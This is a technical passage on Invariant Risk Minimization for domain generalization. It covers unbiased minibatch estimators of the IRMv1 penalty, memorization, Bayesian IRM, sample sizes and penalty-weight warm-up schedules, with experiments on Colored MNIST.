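For a fixed model, let g_i be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the dummy multiplier. Within one environment, these derivatives have mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the derivative of the environment's expected loss, so the penalty we want to estimate is μ².

A minibatch of n independent examples gives an average slope ḡ. Write it as μ + e, where e is the sampling error, with mean zero and variance σ²/n. Its square is μ² + 2μe + e². The middle term averages to zero over many minibatches, but e² is never negative and averages to σ²/n:

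$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{g}^{\,2}\big] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The rule that classifies Colored MNIST digits by shape alone shows how large this bias can be. It is right 75% of the time and its logit is ln 3, so its true slope is zero. Each correctly classified example contributes −0.275 to the slope and each misclassified one +0.824, which gives σ² = 0.226. With 32 examples per environment, the estimated squared slope averages 0.0071. The true squared slope of the colour rule is 0.0075 in each environment, so the average penalty on the invariant shape rule is nearly as large as the true penalty on the spurious colour rule.

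The colour rule's estimate is also too high, at 0.016 and 0.023 in the two environments, so the shape rule still looks better. In the regression example, the ranking reverses. The per-example slopes have variances of 400 and 1,600 under the X1 rule and about 73 and 148 under the ERM rule. With 32 examples per environment, the summed penalty estimate averages 62.5 for the X1 rule and 7.6 for the ERM rule, although the true values are 0 and 0.69. The X1 rule gets the lower average estimate only when each batch has more than about 2,600 examples from each environment.

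Training on squared minibatch slopes therefore minimizes, on average, a different objective:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e + \lambda\,(\mu^e)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\,(\sigma^e)^2 \Big]$$

At n = 1, the two penalty terms add up to the per-example penalty of Yoshida and Slavakis. As n grows, the last term approaches zero, leaving the IRMv1 penalty.

A model can reduce the last term by shrinking its outputs. At λ = 10,000 and n = 32, the term adds 71 per environment for the shape rule and nothing for a model that always outputs the logit 0, whose risk is only 0.13 higher. The bias also reduces the rise in the estimated penalty between the two models. As the shape rule's logit shrinks from 1.10 to 0.89, the average estimate drops from 0.0071 to 0.0060. It then rises by about 3% before falling to zero, which leaves little to keep training away from the useless all-zero model.

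### Multiplying two independent slopes

The cure is to compute the slope twice, on separate random batches, and multiply the results. If A and B are the two slopes, independence gives

$$\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B] = \mu^2.$$

Squaring a slope estimated from a sample also squares its sampling error, which makes the estimated penalty too large on average. Multiplying two slope estimates, A and B, from independent samples avoids this bias because the product of their errors averages to zero.

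Training uses only the gradient of the penalty, and AB also gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient. The gradient of AB with respect to the network's weights is A∇B + B∇A, whose expectation is 2μ∇μ, the gradient of μ². The gradient of A² is 2A∇A, whose expectation is 2μ∇μ plus twice the covariance of A and ∇A. The covariance term arises because A and ∇A are computed from the same examples.

The product can be negative, although the quantity it estimates cannot. For the shape rule, with 32 examples split into two halves of 16, it is negative for about 30% of batches. It is zero for another 40%, because a half with four mistakes has zero slope. Replacing the negative values with zero would reintroduce a bias of 0.0043 in this case. A negative penalty in a training log is normal and needs no correction.

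### Three unbiased estimators

The ways to form such products from one batch of n examples differ in how many pairs of examples they use.

The *half-batch product* multiplies the mean slope of one half of the batch by that of the other half. Each mean has variance 2σ²/n, so the variance of the product is

$$\Big(\mu^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^2 - \mu^4 = \frac{4\sigma^4}{n^2} + \frac{4\sigma^2\mu^2}{n}.$$

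The *average of paired products* matches every example with one partner, multiplies their two slopes and averages over the n/2 pairs. A single product has variance σ⁴ + 2σ²μ², so the average has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^4}{n} + \frac{4\sigma^2\mu^2}{n}.$$

The *average over all pairs* multiplies every example's slope by that of every other example:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} g_i\,g_j = \bar{g}^{\,2} - \frac{s^2}{n}$$

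Here s² is the sample variance of the slopes, with n − 1 in the denominator. The right side shows that this estimator is the squared slope with an estimate of its bias subtracted. Its variance is

$$\frac{2\sigma^4}{n(n-1)} + \frac{4\sigma^2\mu^2}{n}.$$

All three estimators have the same μ² term but differ in the σ⁴ term, which is the only one left when the model is invariant. With 32 examples, the average of paired products uses 16 pairs, the half-batch product uses 256, and the average over all pairs uses 496. The table compares the three estimators for the shape rule and for the colour rule in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time.

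| Estimate from 32 examples | Shape: average | Shape: standard deviation | Colour: average | Colour: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared slope | 0.0071 | 0.010 | 0.0160 | 0.017 |
| half-batch product | 0 | 0.014 | 0.0075 | 0.023 |
| average of paired products | 0 | 0.057 | 0.0075 | 0.070 |
| average over all pairs | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0075 | 0.020 |

The average over all pairs is the best of the unbiased estimators, and for the shape rule it is hardly noisier than the squared slope. It needs the slope of each example, whereas automatic differentiation of a mean loss returns only the average. With two classes the closed form supplies the individual slopes. If `f` holds the logits of one environment's batch and `y` the labels, this PyTorch code computes the estimate:

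```
g = f * (torch.sigmoid(f) - y)
n = len(g)
penalty = (g.sum()**2 - (g**2).sum()) / (n * (n - 1))
```

All these estimates are noisy at n = 32. The standard deviation of the half-batch product is nearly twice the value that separates shape from colour, and at λ = 10,000 it amounts to 141 units of loss. Training averages this noise over many steps, but inefficiently. Reducing the standard deviation for the shape rule to 0.00075, a tenth of the colour rule's squared slope, takes about 360 batches of 32, or more than 11,000 examples. A single batch of about 600 examples achieves the same reduction. Larger batches don't give the average of paired products this advantage, because its variance depends only on the total number of examples.

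### The formula and the code from 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues give a minibatch formula and a sample program that compute different things. The formula takes two random minibatches of size b, multiplies the slope of the k-th example in one by that of the k-th example in the other, and sums the b products. They describe this sum as an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient norm, but its expectation is b times the squared norm. Dividing the sum by b, which gives the average product, corrects the error. Without the division, the effective penalty weight is b times the nominal weight, so it changes with the batch size.

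The program in their appendix uses half-batch products, which have the right scale. It works on a small version of the regression example, as follows:

1. It generates two environments of 10,000 examples, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 1.0. Each example has two stable inputs, whose noisy sum is the target, and two spurious ones. All four coefficients start at 1, and the correct values are 1, 1, 0 and 0.
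2. It creates the dummy multiplier with the value 1.0 but gives the optimizer only the four coefficients, so the multiplier never changes.
3. At each iteration it shuffles the examples of each environment, multiplies the predictions by the dummy multiplier and computes the squared error of every example.
4. It averages the errors at even positions and those at odd positions, differentiates each average with respect to the dummy multiplier, and multiplies the two slopes. The option `create_graph=True` keeps a record of the calculation, which the program needs in order to differentiate the product again with respect to the coefficients.
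5. It adds the penalties of the two environments to their total error multiplied by 0.00001, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000, and takes a gradient step. It repeats this 50,000 times.

The shuffling matters because the program generates its data only once. For a fixed dataset, the half-batch product averaged over all random splits equals the average over all pairs. The program draws a new split at each iteration, so its penalty matches this better estimator on average, without computing individual slopes.

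The documentation for DomainLab, a software library for training models on data from several domains, recommends the same approach. Its *Trainer IRM* page describes splitting one minibatch into two subsets and multiplying their gradients, and refers to the 2019 appendix for details.

Code that processes a whole environment at once can square the slope directly. Each training environment of Colored MNIST has 25,000 images, so the bias for the shape rule is 0.000009, about 1/800 of the colour rule's squared slope. A penalty weight of 10,000 raises the bias to 0.09 per environment, which is not negligible compared with a risk of 0.56. But the sampling error in full-batch training is the same at every step, so a slight adjustment of the logits can cancel most of it. This doesn't work with minibatches, because the error changes at each step. Reducing the batch size in full-batch code without changing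 the estimator therefore changes the objective.

### Small batches on Colored MNIST

Small batches gave better models in one experiment, although the variance formulas favour large ones. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly all work on Colored MNIST had followed the 2019 paper in using the full batch of 50,000 images. They retrained seven methods with batches of 1,024. One of them, which they call IRMv0, is IRMv1 with a trainable classifier w, so its penalty is the squared gradient at the current value of w.

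They tested each model in 19 environments, in which colour disagrees with the label between 5% and 95% of the time, and averaged the accuracies. A model that relies only on colour averages 50%. The gap in the table is the difference between a model's accuracy in its best and worst test environments, and "without colour" means ERM on images with colour removed.

| Method | Full batch: accuracy | Full batch: gap | Small batch: accuracy | Small batch: gap |
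|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 3.43 | 68.33% | 2.04 |
| IRMv0 (trainable w) | 65.39% | 4.69 | 68.37% | 1.32 |
| average of seven methods | 67.02% | – | 68.44% | – |
| ERM | 49.19% | 90.72 | – | – |
| without colour | 73.39% | 0.32 | – | – |

The gain for IRMv1 is small but about four times the standard deviation between runs. IRMv0 gained more and matched IRMv1. A trainable w reopens the rescaling loophole in theory, but this did no visible harm here. On a similar dataset made from clothing images, IRMv1 rose from 67.19% to 68.76% and IRMv0 from 66.44% to 69.07%.

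Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss around the solution. Full-batch gradient descent has no randomness, so it can settle in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The noise of small batches moves training out of such minima. Their plots of the loss around two trained IRMv1 models show a flatter region for the small-batch model. They also combined full-batch training with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that directly penalizes sharp minima. This raised IRMv1 to 67.79% and IRMv0 to 66.99%, a little over half of the small-batch gain for each. If sharpness is the cause, the optimizer removed only part of the sharpness.

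Other differences between the runs could explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues kept the original settings for full-batch training but tuned the penalty weight, learning rate and warm-up for small batches. Full-batch training made 500 updates in 500 passes through the data, while small-batch training made almost 10,000 updates in 200 passes. A comparison with equal tuning and equal numbers of updates would separate these effects from the effect of noise.

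The paper does not name the estimator used for the small batches, though it says that the methods follow their official code where it exists. The estimator cannot be inferred from the accuracies either. If the two environments share a batch of 1,024, each supplies 512 examples, and squaring the slope adds a bias of 0.00044 for the shape rule. These runs use a penalty weight of one million, so the bias adds 442 units of loss per environment, and the all-zero model would have a far lower objective. But at this batch size the ridge in the average penalty is still nine times as high as the valley around the shape rule, so a model that has already learned the shapes could stay in the valley and reach about the same accuracy with either estimator.

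### When the model memorizes its training data

An unbiased estimator corrects for the randomness of drawing a minibatch from the training set, but not for overfitting to that set.

Label noise normally prevents a model from fitting every training example, so the model can't shrink its slopes to zero by enlarging its logits. But a large network can memorize every training label, including the quarter that Colored MNIST flips at random. If all its logits have magnitude 10, the slope is −0.0005 in every environment, and even at λ = 10,000 the penalty adds only 0.002 per environment. The total objective is about 0.004, compared with 1.125 for the shape rule. Raising λ cannot fix this, because the network can enlarge its logits further.

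Lin, Dong and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any model with zero loss on all the training data solves the IRM problem, whichever features it uses. Losses cannot be negative, so no other classifier could do better in any environment, and the IRM constraint holds. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because a differentiable risk has zero gradient at its lowest possible value. The whole IRMv1 objective is therefore zero, and IRMv1 has the same solutions as ERM. Cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit, so for a real network this result is an approximation that improves as training continues.

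Lin and colleagues observed the process on Colored MNIST with networks of several widths and training sets of 10,000 and 20,000 images. They first trained by ERM and measured an invariance penalty without applying it. The penalty they plotted is the variance of the risks across environments, to which the same argument applies. They also measured the share of test predictions that changed when the colour changed. Both started low and rose as the network learned colour. The penalty then fell to almost zero as the network memorized its data, while 60% to 70% of the predictions still depended on colour. It fell sooner in wider networks and on the smaller training set. When they included the invariance penalties in the training loss, these also fell to zero, with 20% to 40% of the predictions still depending on colour.

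Accuracy in the reversed test environment fell accordingly as the training set shrank. BIRM is their own method.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | BIRM | ERM without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 11.1% | 63.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

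The training accuracies support the explanation. Shape and colour together can predict at most 85% of the training labels. With 10,000 images and no weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), the IRMv1 network got 95% of the training labels and 22% of the test labels right, so it must have memorized many images. The usual weight decay gave 86% training accuracy and 36% test accuracy. Ten times as much gave 65% and 50%, and a hundred times as much reduced both to chance. Stopping training early raised test accuracy to at most 51%. These ordinary remedies for overfitting reduced the network's use of colour but didn't make it learn the shapes.

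Lin and colleagues found the same decline in a linear regression with four inputs, a model too small to memorize even the smallest training set of 500 examples. Its test error under IRMv1 rose from 2.2 with 5,000 examples to 13.8 with 500. For comparison, the error was about 1 for a model without the spurious inputs and 28 for ERM. Noise in the estimated slopes is the more likely explanation. Small datasets can therefore harm IRMv1 even when the model is too small to memorize them.

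### Averaging over many classifiers

IRMv1 checks whether one particular classifier is optimal in each environment. Bayesian invariant risk minimization (BIRM) replaces that classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, which is wide when the data leave the right coefficients uncertain.

For a given representation Φ, the method estimates a distribution q from the pooled data and another distribution q^e from environment e alone. The penalty for that environment is

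$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q^e}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big],$$

where ln p(D^e | w, Φ) is the log-likelihood of the environment's data, which is minus its total cross-entropy loss. The penalty measures how much better the environment's own classifiers fit its data than the shared ones do. If Φ contains only invariant features, the two distributions approach each other as the data grow, and the penalty tends to zero.

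Both distributions are Gaussian with independent coefficients. Lin and colleagues avoid fitting q^e from scratch at every step by moving the mean of the shared distribution one gradient step on the data from environment e. A small gradient step lowers a loss by an amount proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so to first order the penalty is a squared gradient, as in IRMv1, but averaged over a range of classifiers. A network that has memorized its data can make the gradient vanish at a single classifier, but doing so across the whole range is harder.

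BIRM's penalty is a difference between two averages, which it estimates by sampling classifiers from q and q^e. If the two sets of samples are drawn independently, the noise in the estimate does not shrink as the dataset grows, although the true difference does. BIRM therefore uses the same random numbers for both, which cancels most of the noise.

With 10,000 images, BIRM reached 66.4% accuracy in the reversed environment, close to its training accuracy of 66.7%. It took 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 with the small network used for Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long with a larger image network, and it adds no computation at test time. Its advantage is modest when data is plentiful. On the full Colored MNIST set, Zhang and colleagues found that BIRM beat IRMv1 by 0.8 percentage points with full batches and 0.4 with small ones. Nearly all the methods they tested, including BIRM, lost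 accuracy when the network was wider than the usual 390 units, though BIRM was among the three that held up best.

### How many examples IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* derives explicit sample sizes. It replaces the exact constraint with a tolerance ε: the squared slope, averaged over the environments, may be at most ε. The model must come from a finite set of H candidates. Let L be a bound on the loss of any example, L′ a bound on the size of any per-example slope, ν the acceptable excess risk and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Then ERM needs

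$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

examples, while IRM needs

$$\max\left\{\frac{16\,L'^4}{\kappa^2},\; \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4H}{\delta}.$$

Here κ is the smallest distance between any candidate's penalty and the threshold ε. IRM must estimate the penalties accurately enough to put every candidate on the correct side of the threshold before comparing risks. Standard inequalities bound the error of an average over examples, but the penalty is a squared average, so the paper rewrites it in the proof to make them apply. An average of paired products, for example, meets their requirements.

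These are worst-case guarantees. If the only candidates are the shape rule and the colour rule, ε is halfway between their penalties, and the allowed chance of failure is 5%, the formula requires about 27 million examples. But with 4,000 examples per environment, the average over all pairs already has a standard deviation below 0.002 for either rule, while the two penalties differ by 0.0075.

More data helps ERM only if ERM converges to the right predictor. Under *covariate shift*, where the inputs vary between environments but the relation between the full input and the label does not, ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution and, for a large set of candidate predictors, need nearly the same number of examples. But when a spurious feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased no matter how much data it is trained on. For linear models and enough diverse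 environments, the paper proves that IRM comes within a distance √ε of the correct coefficients with a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes sixteen times as many examples.

The experiments used four versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, colour depends on the label. In the confounded version, it depends on whether the label was flipped, and in the mixed version it depends on both. The covariate-shift version has no flipped labels. It pairs digits with random colours and then discards most pairs in which the colour and digit disagree, so that colour predicts the label but gives no information about it beyond what the shape provides. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, averaged over ten runs.

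| Version | ERM, 5,000 images | IRM, 5,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 24.8% | 25.1% | 28.0% | 67.2% |
| confounded | 32.1% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| mixed | 37.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 67.2% |
| covariate shift | 76.1% | 71.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

As the theory predicts, neither method had a clear advantage under covariate shift. In the other three versions, more data helped only IRM. With 5,000 images, IRM was no better than ERM in two of these versions and barely better in the third. On the original version, IRM reached 39.6% with 10,000 images and 50.4% with 30,000. Lin and colleagues measured 35.6% and 63.5% at these sizes, so IRM needed tens of thousands of images for this simple task in two independent implementations.

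Memorization explains the need for so many images better than noise in the slopes does. The IRM runs took 1,000 steps with batches of 512 regardless of training set size, so they went over a set of 1,000 images hundreds of times and a set of 60,000 only about ten times. Noise does not fully explain the results because 5,000 images give each environment 2,500, which is enough to tell the slopes of the colour rule from zero. Noise combined with a large λ could push a model towards the all-zero solution, but its accuracy would then be near 50%, and an accuracy of 25% means that the model relied on colour.

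## Raising the penalty weight during training

Experiments with IRMv1 on neural networks usually begin with a warm-up, during which the penalty weight λ is zero or small and training is close to ERM, and then raise λ sharply. The length of the warm-up strongly affects the results and is hard to choose using the training environments alone.

### The schedule in the 2019 code

The Colored MNIST script by Arjovsky and colleagues makes 501 updates, each on the full training set. The penalty weight is 1 for the first 190 updates and about 91,257 for the rest. In outline, each update computes its loss like this:

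```
lam = 91257.0 if step >= 190 else 1.0
loss = risk + weight_decay + lam * penalty
if lam > 1.0:
    loss = loss / lam
```

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes this schedule as starting at 0, but the code starts it at 1. The difference hardly matters, because at the ERM solution a weight of 1 adds less than 1% to the loss.

The last two lines of the code divide the whole loss by λ after the jump. This leaves the best model unchanged, because it scales the risk, the weight decay and the penalty by the same factor. In plain gradient descent, it has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 91,257. Without it, the gradient of the penalty would suddenly be 91,257 times larger, and a learning rate that suited the warm-up could make training diverge. However, the division also makes the gradient of the risk 91,257 times smaller, so any further improvement in the risk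 is very slow.

### Adam's memory of earlier gradients

The script uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight in the network. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying the loss by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the steps if the constant stays the same throughout training, but the jump in the penalty weight changes that constant partway through.

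With Adam's default settings, the average of the gradients covers roughly the last 10 updates and the average of their squares roughly the last 1,000. If the gradient suddenly grows much larger, the first average adjusts long before the second, and the steps become too big. If the jump comes after a long warm-up, the steps reach about 6.6 times their usual size 12 updates later. The effect is weaker early in training because Adam corrects for its averages starting at zero. After a jump at update 190, the steps would reach only about 2.8 times their usual size.

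Dividing the loss by λ can cause the opposite problem, making the steps too small. In a model with two coefficients, a logit for shape and a logit for colour, the gradient of the total risk has length 0.86 at the start of training, when both are zero. At the ERM solution, the gradient of the penalty has length 0.011. Multiplying it by 91,257 would give about 1,000, but the division keeps it at 0.011. The average of the squared gradients still reflects the much larger gradients from early training, which shrinks the steps. If the gradient falls to a tenth of its earlier size at update 190 and stays there, the steps are still only about 17% of their usual size at update 500.

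Creating a new optimizer at the jump removes both problems, because the averages then contain only gradients from the new objective. The 2019 script keeps the same optimizer throughout. DomainBed, a software suite for comparing such methods, creates a new Adam optimizer at the jump and does not divide the loss.

The division also interacts with a small constant, 0.00000001 by default, that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A risk gradient of 0.001 on some weight becomes 0.000000011 after division by 91,257, which is about the size of this constant. Once the penalty's gradient has faded, Adam's steps on that weight are only about half as large as they would be without the constant. The division can therefore slow training as well as stabilize it, depending on the optimizer and the size of the gradients.

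### Why a heavy penalty fails from the start

The two-coefficient model also shows why the weight starts low. Let a be the logit for shape and b the logit for colour, so that the model outputs ±a ± b. Assume the two features are as reliable as in Colored MNIST and are independent given the label.

An untrained network typically outputs logits near zero, where the slopes are also near zero. At λ = 10,000, the objective has a local minimum at about a = 0.0002 and b = 0, where its value is 1.386, the risk of guessing. Increasing the shape logit alone raises the objective to about 83 before it falls again towards the shape rule. The lowest path gives colour a small negative logit along the way but still crosses a ridge of about 2.5. At the weight in the 2019 script, the ridge is above 12. Gradient descent with small steps cannot cross it, so the model keeps guessing.

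After a warm-up, the model starts from the ERM solution, with a = 1.10 and b = 1.735. The gradient of the risk is zero there, so the penalty alone determines the direction of the first step. The penalty's gradient is −0.005 for shape and +0.010 for colour, so a gradient descent step raises the shape logit and lowers the colour logit, as intended.

From there, a downhill route leads to the shape rule. The table lists points along the route where the two environments' slopes stay equal and opposite. The last two columns are for the test environment, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

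| Colour logit | Shape logit | Training risk | Penalty | Test accuracy | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.735 (ERM) | 1.10 | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 10% | 1.38 |
| 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.742 | 0.0030 | 75% | 1.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.808 | 0.0013 | 75% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.930 | 0.0003 | 75% | 0.73 |
| 0 (shape rule) | 1.10 | 1.125 | 0 | 75% | 0.56 |

The path that keeps the penalty low is narrow. If the colour logit falls to 1.0 while the shape logit stays at 1.10, the penalty rises to 0.0116, well above its value at the ERM solution. To avoid this, the shape logit has to rise first and fall later. Large steps can leave the path, and if they bring both logits near zero, the model's predictions are close to chance.

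Test accuracy reaches its maximum very early on this route. As soon as the shape logit exceeds the colour logit, shape decides every prediction, and accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. The test risk is then still 1.13, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Even with a colour logit of 0.5, the risk is higher than for guessing, because the model is far too confident whenever colour and shape agree. In a real network the change is more gradual, since some digits are easier to recognize than others. Studies of warm-up length report accuracy, so a schedule can look successful while the model still relies on colour.

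### How long the warm-up should last

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested different warm-up lengths on Colored MNIST. They used nine training methods meant to make models robust to changes of environment, including IRMv1 and V-REx. Each run began with 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs (passes through the training data) of ERM and continued with one of five penalty weights. For IRMv1, the weights ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

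Without a warm-up, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. The best result for IRMv1 was 54.0% accuracy in the reversed environment, close to the 50% expected from guessing and consistent with a model stuck near zero. With the best warm-up, IRMv1 reached 68.9%, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on images without colour. Too long a warm-up could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the best length varied across methods with no clear pattern.

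*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* maps the test accuracy of IRMv1 over both warm-up length and penalty weight. Only some combinations work, so tuning one setting while holding the other at a poor value can miss them all. Accuracy depends more strongly on the two settings in a modified version of the dataset, where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. Because the two environments differ by only 5 percentage points, relying on colour produces smaller slopes. In the main comparison, IRMv1 reached 67.3% test accuracy on the original dataset and 76.8% on the modified one, compared with 72.2% and 86.5% for networks trained without colour.

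Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of warm-up epochs has an essentially unpredictable effect, which they attribute to the shape of the penalty. They plotted the penalty for the two-bit example with squared error. The first input agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the second agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The penalty is low around zero, which explains why training from random weights fails. Between the ERM solution and the invariant one, there are long, narrow ravines and places where the path goes uphill.

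Their plot may make Colored MNIST look harder than it is. The first input in their example is reliable enough for the extra zero-slope predictors to exist, but shape in Colored MNIST is not. That is why the table has a downhill route. On Colored MNIST, a ravine is still an obstacle, but training doesn't necessarily have to climb a hill.

A long warm-up can also do harm if the network memorizes its training images before λ jumps. The penalty has already vanished by then, so multiplying it by a larger λ has little effect on the network. Lin and colleagues found that wider networks reach this stage sooner, so a warm-up length tuned on one network may be too long for another.

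This suggests raising λ when the model starts to overfit. To detect this, one can hold back some data from each training environment and watch for the point where the risk keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on the held-back data. By then the network has had time to learn both features, and the slopes have not yet disappeared. The rule requires no test data, but it gives only the latest sensible time to raise λ. It does not show whether the network has learned the stable feature yet, because colour alone can reduce the risk in both environments.

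The penalty weight can also be raised gradually instead of in a single jump. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* started with a weight of 0 and raised it a little in each epoch. Its better runs exceeded 70% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy. Runs failed when the penalty was too heavy, because the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. They also failed when it was too light, with training accuracy above 80% and test accuracy of about 10%, as under ERM. After finding the 2019 code, the author concluded that starting as ERM mattered more than whether the weight then rose gradually or at once.

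In the two-coefficient model, there is a clear reason to raise λ gradually. As λ grows from 10 to several hundred, the minimum of the objective moves smoothly along the route in the table, and the model can follow it in small steps. If λ jumps instead, the minimum moves almost to the end of the route at once, and the model has to descend the ravine without intermediate minima to follow. But a gradual increase takes more updates, and in a network large enough to memorize its data, each update brings the slopes closer to zero.

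### Starting from the right answer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poor starting points were the only problem. If they were, a network that already ignored colour should continue to ignore it. They first trained a network on images without colour, then continued training on the coloured images with six methods, including IRMv1 at λ = 100,000, using the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy drifted away from its starting level as the networks began to rely on colour.

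They suggest that the constraints may allow solutions that use colour, or that the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraints. Neither explains the drift in the two-coefficient model, because the extra zero-slope predictors do not exist at these reliabilities, and at λ = 100,000 the best nearby model has a colour logit of only about 0.002.

Unlike this model, a network can memorize its training labels, which makes the penalty less effective at discouraging the use of colour. This would explain why even a very large λ did not keep the networks from drifting, though the experiment did not measure memorization. If memorization is the cause, stopping soon after the jump would help more than raising λ further. In another part of the study, Zhang and colleagues considered stopping points only up to 48 epochs for IRMv1 networks that started with good features and could still change them,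 which fits this explanation.

### Conflict between the risk and the penalty

At each update, the gradients of the risk and the penalty may point in different directions. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When it is negative, a small gradient descent step on either term alone raises the other.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* measured this similarity for IRMv1 and six other penalties, averaging over the 50 epochs after the warm-up. It was low for all of them across a range of penalty weights, and the paper attributes much of the difficulty of tuning to this conflict.

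The gradients of the penalty and the risk must conflict at some point if the method is to work, because the shape rule has a higher training risk than the ERM solution, and moving from the ERM solution to the shape rule raises the risk. In the two-coefficient model, the cosine similarity between the gradients is −0.96 at the point on the route where the colour logit is 1.0. There, a descent step on the penalty reduces reliance on colour and increases reliance on shape, while a descent step on the risk does the reverse. If the similarity were near 1, the penalty would add nothing to ERM. A low similarity therefore indicates how delicate the balance is, but it is not evidence that a schedule is wrong.

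The same paper raises a further objection to a fixed λ. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model has a lower risk without a higher penalty, or a lower penalty without a higher risk. Plotting the risks of these models against their penalties gives a curve called the *Pareto front*. Minimizing the risk plus λ times the penalty can reach only the parts of this curve that bulge towards the origin. No value of λ leads to a part that bends the other way, and raising λ makes the solution jump from one side of that part to the other.

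The curve is convex along the whole route in the table. Removing one unit of penalty raises the risk by about 9 units near the ERM solution, by 39 and then 122 in the middle, and by over 600 near the shape rule. Each compromise between risk and penalty therefore corresponds to some value of λ, and on Colored MNIST the difficulty is more likely to be in reaching the solution than in the shape of the curve. A deep network, or an objective with more than one penalty, may behave differently.

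The paper's own method, PAIR, replaces the schedule with weights that it recalculates at every update, though it still needs a warm-up with ERM. The user sets a preference for each objective, and after the warm-up PAIR aims to equalize the products of each loss and its preference. At each update, it solves a linear program to find non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the gradients should move the losses towards the desired balance without raising the loss that is furthest from it.

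The usual preferences are 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the V-REx penalty. At a risk of 0.56, the IRMv1 penalty would have to be 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for its product with its preference to equal that of the risk. No finite dataset could confirm such a small value, so in practice this setting means making the penalty as small as possible.

PAIR reached 69.2% on Colored MNIST and 83.7% on the modified version. Because PAIR adds the V-REx penalty, comparing it with IRMv1 alone would not isolate the effect of changing the weights during training. The paper therefore also reports results for the same three terms with fixed weights, which reached 65.8% and 81.6%. Changing the weights added 2 to 3 points, although the results with fixed weights varied by a similar amount between runs. In a separate test on the modified dataset, an extensive search over warm-up lengths and both penalty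 weights did no better than PAIR. PAIR was also less sensitive to warm-up length.

*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (Ballas, 2025) also treats conflicting gradients early in training as the problem, but it changes the model's parameters rather than a penalty weight. Near the start of training, the method searches for parameters at which the environments' gradients agree, then continues training from there. It was competitive on five image benchmarks and improved several earlier methods when combined with them. The adaptive λ of Wang, Lai and Zhong, described earlier, is closer to the original kind of schedule, since the training process itself raises the weight.

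### Preparing features before the penalty

A warm-up helps because it gives the network features to choose from, but ERM supplies them unevenly. Colour is easy to learn and predicts the training labels well, so the network may rely on it before it has learned the shapes. Zhang and colleagues propose a different preparation, which they call Bonsai:

1. Train a first network by ERM, stopping before it overfits.
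2. Split the training data into the examples that this network classifies correctly and those that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network to minimize its loss on whichever of the two groups it currently does worse on. Repeat the split and the training if more features are needed.
4. Train one new network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a separate last layer for each. The shared layers then contain all the features.

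On Colored MNIST, the first network predicts mostly from colour, so the second group consists mainly of images whose colour disagrees with the label. A network that relied on colour would fail on that group. Shape is about equally reliable in both groups, so the second network has to learn the shapes.

The table gives accuracy in the reversed environment for IRMv1 and for ERM after each kind of start.

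| Start of training | IRMv1 | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 54.0% | 27.3% |
| ERM warm-up | 68.9% | 27.3% |
| Bonsai, features still trainable | 66.5% | 43.4% |
| Bonsai, features frozen | 69.9% | 35.6% |

IRMv1 performed best with frozen features, when only the last layer can change. The penalty was still necessary, since ERM with the same features reached only 35.6%. When the features were trainable, Bonsai was slightly worse for IRMv1 than an ordinary warm-up. These results fit the drift from the perfect start, because freezing the features prevents the network from rebuilding them around colour or memorized images.

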